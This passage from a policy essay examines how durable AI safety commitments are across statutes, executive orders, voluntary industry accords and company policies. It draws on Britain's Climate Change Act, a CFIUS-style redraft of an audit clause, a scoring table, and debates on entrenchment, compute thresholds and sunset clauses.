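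Whether a voluntary promise is good enough depends mostly on what the company would lose by keeping it. Companies will probably keep paying outsiders who find bugs, because this costs little and improves their products. They may also keep a promise to publish test results, at least while the results are good. Holding back a finished model while a rival sells a similar one is much more expensive, so a company's promise to do that is a poor guarantee.

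### How the forms compare

| Form | Who can end it | How fast | Would outsiders notice? | What a breach costs | What a change of leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as SB 53 | The legislature, usually with the governor or president; Congress or a court can override a state's law | Usually months or years | Yes, if someone repeals it; less so if officials stop enforcing it | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to 3% of revenue in the EU | Leaves the text in force but may weaken enforcement |
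| Executive action, such as the June 2026 order | The sitting president | A day | Yes, if he revokes it; often not if officials neglect it | Usually nothing, if the action only asks companies to cooperate | Exposes it to revocation, especially by another party |
| Company promise to a government, such as the Accord | Each company for itself | At once | Only if someone checks | Bad press, and perhaps an FTC case | A new president may stop asking, or a new chief executive may stop answering |
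| Company's own policy | Its management or board | Days | Yes, if it publishes a new version; often not if it ignores the old one | Bad press, or a fine where a law requires compliance | Lets a new chief executive rewrite it |

A company's promise to a government is unusual because it depends on both the company's leader and the government's. The administration that received the 2023 commitments ended when Biden left office, although nearly all the companies that made them still existed. The Accord has the same weakness, since Trump's successor may have no interest in an agreement that Trump signed. By contrast, California's SB 53 will stay in force after Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed it, leaves office in January 2027, even if his successor ignores it. But a fine under the law still requires an attorney general who is willing to sue.

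The same commitment can exist in several of these forms at once, which makes it harder to end quietly. OpenAI's commitment to outside testing, for example, now appears in its own announcements and in the Accord. SB 53 requires the company to disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing each new frontier model, and the EU code normally calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models. To end outside testing, a future chief executive could rewrite OpenAI's policy in a day and ignore the Accord without a penalty. But the change would show up in the next report that California requires, and OpenAI would still have to convince the European Commission that it was managing its risks properly without outside testers.

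## Writing a commitment that outlasts its author

A minister or chief executive who wants a promise to survive a successor has seven things to settle, preferably in this order:

1. State a duty that an outsider can check.
2. Put it in the hardest legal form available.
3. Name a body to carry it out, and give it its own money.
4. Arrange for someone outside that body to check its work.
5. Attach a consequence to breaking the duty.
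6. Give someone a stake in keeping it.
7. Fix how and when people may revise it.

The order matters because a duty must be defined before an auditor can check it, and a breach must be found before a court can penalise it. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 deals with all seven. Eight prime ministers have governed under it, which makes it a useful precedent for people writing AI rules.

### How Britain wrote its climate target into law

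In early 2005, two campaigners at Friends of the Earth drafted a climate bill because they thought the government's own plan was inadequate. MPs from the three main parties introduced it that July, and 412 MPs eventually supported it, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025). The Labour government resisted until David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, took up the idea in September 2006. Labour didn't want to be the only major party against a climate law, so it announced its own bill two months later. In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for that bill and only five Conservatives voted against it.

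The Act requires a named minister, the Secretary of State, to ensure that Britain's net emissions in 2050 are a set percentage below their 1990 level. The figure was 80% in 2008 and has been at least 100%, or net zero, since June 2019.

Few ministers will still be in office in 2050, so the Act also requires a limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for every five-year period. The government must set each budget 12 years ahead, so every government inherits budgets from its predecessors and sets one that its successors must meet.

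The independent Climate Change Committee advises on the budgets and reports on progress every year. Ministers have to reply to its reports but can reject its advice. Section 3 of the UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008* requires them to publish their reasons if they change the 2050 target in a way the committee didn't recommend. Ministers also choose how to cut emissions, but their plan must be capable of meeting the budgets. Cameron had wanted the committee to set the targets, but Labour kept that power for ministers.

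### How the Act fared under later governments

Conservative prime ministers held office from 2010 to 2024, and for most of that time they kept or strengthened the Act. Theresa May's government raised the target to net zero, and Boris Johnson's set a budget that requires a 78% cut by about 2035.

Ministers' plans for meeting the carbon budgets were weaker. In July 2022 the High Court ruled the government's plan unlawful because it didn't explain in enough detail how the emissions cuts would happen. Ministers published a new plan in March 2023, and the court ruled that one unlawful too in May 2024. Labour won the election two months later and had to write a third plan.

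The Liberal Democrat MP Pippa Heylings writes in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that emissions have fallen by almost 42% since the Act became law. The Act's contribution is hard to isolate, since cheaper renewables and the decline of coal cut emissions in other countries too.

On 2 October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) claimed that the Act forces ministers to adopt policies that raise energy bills and drive out industry, and proposed a strategy based on cheap energy instead. May called the plan a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded ‘catastrophic mistake’ by May*). Carbon Brief correctly objected that the Act doesn't prescribe any policy. But a binding limit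 rules out every plan that would exceed it, so Badenoch was right that the Act restricts ministers, as its supporters intended.

The next carbon budget, for 2038 to 2042, was legally due by the end of June 2026, so the government had to ask Parliament to approve it while two opposition parties were campaigning against net zero. On 23 June the House of Lords voted 61 to 60 to express regret about the budget, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The vote didn't block the budget, and the Commons approved it the next day by 329 to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Without a legal deadline, ministers could have put off this vote as they put off the AI bill.

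Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, planned to bring a motion on 2 September 2026 to repeal the Act. Heylings writes that the party dropped it the night before. Bowie had just become the party's energy spokesman, and the procedure he was using is for backbenchers, so the party may not have changed its mind about repeal.

Repeal now depends mostly on the next general election, due by August 2029. A barrister told Carbon Brief that repealing the Act without a similar replacement would breach Britain's climate treaties. A government determined to repeal it might accept that risk, and the Lords could only delay a repeal bill.

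A hostile government might be able to make the target much weaker without repealing the Act. Section 2 lets the minister change the percentage by an order that both houses approve, if there have been significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy. May's government used this power to adopt net zero after a 90-minute debate in the Commons. A later government could argue that other countries' retreat from their targets is also a significant development, and use the same power to lower the figure.

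### Taking the steps one at a time

A duty is easy to check if it states who must do what, to which models and by when. The minister's pledge that "all frontier models will be tested by a public body before release" includes only part of this. A better version would require the institute to test every model on a published list for at least four weeks and publish a dated report before the developer gives any customer access. Without this detail, officials can later count reading the company's own results as a test, and nobody can prove them wrong.

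A statute is usually the most binding legal form available, but a minister who waits for one may leave office first. The minister can instead start the tests under existing powers and publish a draft bill the same day, so that the bill is ready when Parliament has time or an accident creates demand for it. Whittlestone similarly recommends preparing blueprints for regulation that isn't politically possible yet.

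A policy set only by executive order can be revoked by the next president. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, then less than 17 months later signed one for a voluntary review of new models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes this as a full circle. A statute could have spared developers both changes. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, Carvao wants Congress to pass one that defines a narrow class of models to test, sets time limits for the reviews and protects trade secrets.

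Next, an office has to be responsible for the work every week. Otherwise, the commitment lapses the first time everyone is busy. If the office has no money of its own, its staff will be on loan from departments that can call them back. A separate budget line for several years makes a cut visible, though it doesn't prevent one.

The outside check has to come from someone who doesn't answer to the people doing the work and who knows what the duty is. The US framework for reviewing frontier models fails the second requirement because the government hasn't published it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders can't tell, among other things, which models the framework covers.

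A consequence needs to cost more than the breach is worth. If a company saves G by breaking the duty, and has a chance p of paying a fine F, the fine deters it only when

p × F > G.

A company with a 50% chance of paying a $1 million fine still gains, on average, from any shortcut worth more than $500,000. An automatic consequence, such as a ban on selling a model without a report, works better than one that an official must choose to impose, because the official will be tempted to make exceptions. The Climate Change Act sets no fine for ministers, but campaigners can take them to court, and a judge can order them to write a new plan by a fixed date.

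People who would lose something from repeal are more likely to resist it. Murray reports in *'A terrible decision for business'* that business groups objected to the Conservative promise of repeal because they feared it would undermine investment. By then many companies had planned around the targets. Beament, in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040*, cites a study by the Confederation of British Industry's economics consultancy, which found that the net zero economy supported 1.1 million workers in 2025. That figure counts everyone in the sector, and many of them would keep their jobs without the Act.

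For AI, Whittlestone suggests policies that reduce risk and also serve goals politicians already have. A government that can measure what new models do is better prepared for cyberattacks and better at spotting useful technology. She insists that the second benefit must be real. A false one wouldn't last anyway, because the next minister would look for it and not find it. Giving people a stake is also risky, because consultants who earn money from a test will defend it even after it has stopped finding problems.

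If the author says nothing about revising the rule, it will either go out of date or give its opponents a good argument for scrapping it.

An author with little time or support should start with the wording and the outside check. A company can publish a precise duty and a dated report without permission, and both will help anyone who later tries to turn the commitment into law.

### Redrafting a clause of the Accord

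The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies. If a purchase could threaten national security, the committee can make the companies sign an agreement that reduces the risk. By law, the agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

Martin applied this test to the Accord in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the Accord, the companies write that they "believe" each of them "should" set up four layers of control. Martin writes that a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could ever prove them false. The companies use "will" for only one promise, to meet regularly and agree on standards.

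He is slightly too harsh about the wording. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a line near the end of the Accord in which the companies say they "are committed to doing this". But that line specifies no action or deadline, so it doesn't help anyone prove a breach.

The clause on outside audits asks each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls work as intended. A version that meets the CFIUS test might read:

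> Before the company gives any customer access to a frontier model, an outside auditor will test whether the controls in the company's published safety policy work. The federal AI institute will choose the auditor and pay it from a fee the company pays the institute. The company will give the auditor the model and all the records it asks for at least 30 days before release. The auditor will publish its findings, leaving out trade secrets, and send the full report to the institute, which may inspect the company's records at any time. The company will not release the model until the auditor has publicly confirmed that the controls work. If the company releases it sooner, it will pay 1% of its yearly revenue. Each January the institute will publish its definition of a frontier model, with reasons for any change.

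| Requirement | The Accord's clause | The redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The company can release a model whatever the auditor finds | Release waits until the controls work |
| Verifiable | The company needn't publish anything | Anyone can look for a report dated before the release |
| Monitorable | No public body receives the results | The institute gets the full report and can inspect records |
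| Enforceable | No penalty | A fine of 1% of revenue |

The redraft is harder to agree to than the original. Six leaders signed the Accord's single page after one meeting, and some of them would probably have refused the redraft. An author may have to choose between a weak clause that everyone signs and a strong one that only careful companies accept.

The clause also needs a law behind it. CFIUS can impose its terms because Congress gave it that power, and no American agency has similar power over the release of AI models. Until one does, the government could put the clause into its own contracts for AI models. A company that broke the clause would risk losing its contract, but this wouldn't affect companies that sell nothing to the government.

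Even a legal power's effect depends on whether officials use it. CFIUS's site visits fell from 79 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the number of agreements it was monitoring fell only from 242 to 234, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. The administration had changed its policy to rely less on such agreements, but the legal test for them stayed the same.

### Scoring three commitments

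A rough score can show where a commitment is weak. In the table below, 0 means a feature is missing, 1 means it is partly present and 2 means it is fully present. The British entry is the government's commitment to test advanced models for dangerous abilities through UK AISI. The scale is only an illustration, and nobody has validated it.

| Question | The Accord | UK AISI | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
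| Is the duty specific? | 1: it now has dates, but no test for "robust" controls | 1: a list of tasks, but no promise to test any particular model | 2: publish a framework, follow it, report incidents within 15 days |
| Is it hard to reverse? | 0: any company can leave at once | 0: a minister can close the institute alone | 2: only a new law or a court can end it |
| Does it have a body and a budget? | 1: a team in each company, but no public body | 2: about 100 staff and £66 million a year | 1: existing state offices with other work to do |
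| Does an outsider check? | 1: an auditor, whom the company chooses | 1: published findings and questions from MPs, but no regular audit | 1: published documents, but no compulsory audit |
| Is there a consequence? | 0: none stated | 0: none for the government or for a developer that refuses access | 1: up to $1 million per violation |
| Does it have defenders? | 1: companies that prefer it to a law | 2: ministers, security agencies and some developers | 1: state officials, but few people who would lose money |
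| Total out of 12 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Several of these scores are debatable. The Accord gets 1 for its outside check because an independent auditor is more than most companies had before. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a testing method, so one company's clean report may mean much less than another's.

The Accord scores 0 for consequences because its text states none for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Companies could still face penalties under other laws. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. But those laws would punish harm or deception, and a company could miss every deadline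 in the Accord without harming or deceiving anyone.

SB 53 gets the full 2 points for a specific duty because anyone can see whether a company has published its framework. Someone who cares more about the framework's contents might give the law 1, since a company can fill its framework with vague promises. SB 53 also gets 2 for difficulty of reversal, although Congress could override it along with every similar state law.

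If reasonable people can differ by a point on several questions, the two-point gap between UK AISI and SB 53 means very little. Adding up the scores also assumes that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. UK AISI's staff and budget have made up for its lack of a legal basis so far, but a minister could end the institute with a single decision. The institute has already survived a change of government and another change of prime minister, while SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, under the governor who signed it.

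The Climate Change Act would score 11, losing a point only because the courts can't fine ministers. That doesn't support the scale either, because several of the questions come from studying the Act. In a proper test, people would score a few hundred old commitments without knowing what happened to them. If the commitments with high scores had lasted longer, the scale would be worth using for forecasts.

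### Should one government bind the next?

These steps work just as well for a bad rule as for a good one, and they take a choice away from later voters, who will know more about the technology than the author did.

Legal scholars have debated a strong form of commitment called legislative entrenchment, in which an ordinary majority passes a law and specifies that a later legislature can repeal it only with a larger majority, such as two thirds of the votes. The traditional view in Britain and the United States is that a legislature can't do this.

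In *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that the traditional rule against entrenchment had no good basis and that courts should drop it. Legislatures bind their successors all the time by borrowing money, building dams and starting wars. If Congress can leave its successors a debt they must repay, Posner and Vermeule saw no reason in principle why it couldn't leave them a statute they can't easily repeal. Entrenchment might even help, because people could rely on a promise the next election wouldn't cancel.

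John C. Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that entrenching an ordinary statute is unconstitutional. Critics can also point out that a debt leaves a later Congress with less money but free to pass any law it likes, whereas an entrenched statute restricts the vote itself. Suppose a party with 51 of 100 seats passes an AI law and requires 67 votes to repeal it. After the next election, 34 members could keep the law in force against the other 66. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport (2003) objected specifically to this imbalance and argued that a rule should need a supermajority for repeal only if it needed one to pass.

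The critics have been right in practice. In 2011 the British Parliament passed a law that normally allowed an early general election only if two thirds of all MPs voted for one. Boris Johnson fell short of that in 2019, so Parliament passed a short act by simple majority that set the election date anyway. Anyone writing a commitment into British law therefore can't rely on a clause that forbids repeal.

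A government can make its commitment expensive to repeal. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the US Supreme Court accepted that Congress could change the accounting rules for savings banks, but held the government liable for breaking contracts that promised some of those banks the old treatment. Under this approach, a later government can still change the policy but must compensate people who relied on it. This is also undemocratic in one respect, since an unpopular government could sign expensive contracts in its last month.

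Posner and Vermeule's comparison partly holds for AI. A government that lets a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model also binds its successors, because nobody can recall the copies. Failing to make a rule can therefore limit later voters more than making one, since they can at least repeal a rule. But a safety rule can also do permanent harm. If it delays a useful drug by three years, a later repeal won't help the patients who died in that time.

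The case for lasting protection is therefore strongest where the harm would be irreversible and people broadly agree that it would be a harm, as with help making biological weapons. It is weaker for rules that express one side's view of how to divide AI's burdens and benefits. In either case, an author can reasonably require changes to be slow and public, as long as they remain possible. The Climate Change Act mostly does this. Ministers can reject the committee's advice, but they have to respond to it publicly.

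### Fixing the aim and revising the numbers

Fixed numbers cause particular trouble in AI rules. Biden's order and SB 53 used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks above 10²⁵. Lawmakers chose these thresholds because computing power is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model. But computing power is only a stand-in for what the model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

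The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continues, a model that needs C₀ operations today will need

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

after t months. In five years, developers could match a model at the 10²⁶ threshold with about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, or less than 1% of the original figure. A company could then build it without coming anywhere near the threshold. The number also goes wrong in the other direction, because large companies keep spending more on training. Models above 10²⁶ will become common, and some will be harmless by the standards of the day. The law would then demand paperwork for ordinary products while missing small models with dangerous abilities.

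An author can avoid this by putting the aim in the statute and the numerical threshold in a schedule that a named body updates. The statute might bar developers from releasing a model that gives serious help with a mass-casualty weapon unless its safeguards have passed an independent test. The schedule would specify which models need the test this year, and could use test results as well as computing power to identify them. The EU has a version of this arrangement, in which the Commission can amend the threshold unless the Parliament or the member governments object.

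Whoever can update the schedule can also empty it. A minister who dislikes the tests could raise the threshold to 10³⁰ and leave the stated aim in place. One protection is to require the testing institute to publish advice before any change, and the minister to give written reasons for rejecting it. Another is a ratchet, under which the minister can add models to the list by order but needs a vote in the legislature to remove a whole class of them. However, a ratchet lets outdated duties pile up because removing them takes much more effort than adding them, and developers learn to fight every addition as if it were permanent.

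An aim can also be too broad to guide anyone. Britain's net zero target is precise, yet before the 2026 vote a committee of MPs warned that decisions such as airport expansion made it look like a "conditional ambition rather than a binding national obligation", according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*. An aim such as "safe AI" would leave ministers far more room for such decisions. The nearer-term numbers make the aim binding on today's officials, so someone has to keep those numbers up to date.

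### Review dates and sunset clauses

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law should therefore expire after 19 years. He chose 19 years because he estimated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive when a law passed would have died by then. Madison replied that people couldn't plan or hold property safely if all their rights regularly expired, and that the living owe something for improvements that earlier generations paid for.

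A sunset clause applies Jefferson's idea to a single law, which ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review date only requires someone to report on how the law is working, and the law continues even if nobody acts on the report.

Suppose a testing law expires every five years, and each renewal has an 80% chance of passing. To last 20 years, the law must be renewed three times, so its chance of lasting that long is 0.8³, or about 51%. If the law had no sunset clause and a 1% risk of repeal each year, its chance of lasting 20 years would be about 82%.

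In 1994, the US Congress passed a ban on certain semi-automatic weapons with a sunset clause that limited it to ten years. Congress didn't renew the ban, and it expired in September 2004. The time limit had helped win votes for the ban, so its supporters may have had to choose between a ten-year ban and no ban at all.

Sunset clauses can also fail to end a law. In 1974, Britain passed a temporary anti-terrorism law that Parliament had to renew regularly. MPs kept renewing or replacing it until 2000, when they made most of its powers permanent. If renewal becomes routine, the clause reassures people even though legislators no longer seriously examine whether the law still works.

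A review date is safer for a commitment that has few active supporters, but it is easy to ignore. Officials can publish the report late, or ask a question too narrow to reveal any problems. The author can make this harder by naming the reviewer, listing what the review must measure, and giving ministers a fixed time to reply. A review also gives opponents a regular chance to reopen the law. That risk is worth taking if the technology has changed since the last review, but not if nothing has happened.

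Whether a rule should continue or expire by default depends on which mistake would be harder to undo. A rule that keeps dangerous models off the market could require a review every two years and stay in force until the legislature changes it. A sunset clause makes more sense for an emergency power to seize a company's computers or ban a model without giving reasons, because officials rarely give up such powers voluntarily. A single AI law could contain both, with the rule continuing by default and the emergency powers expiring after two years.
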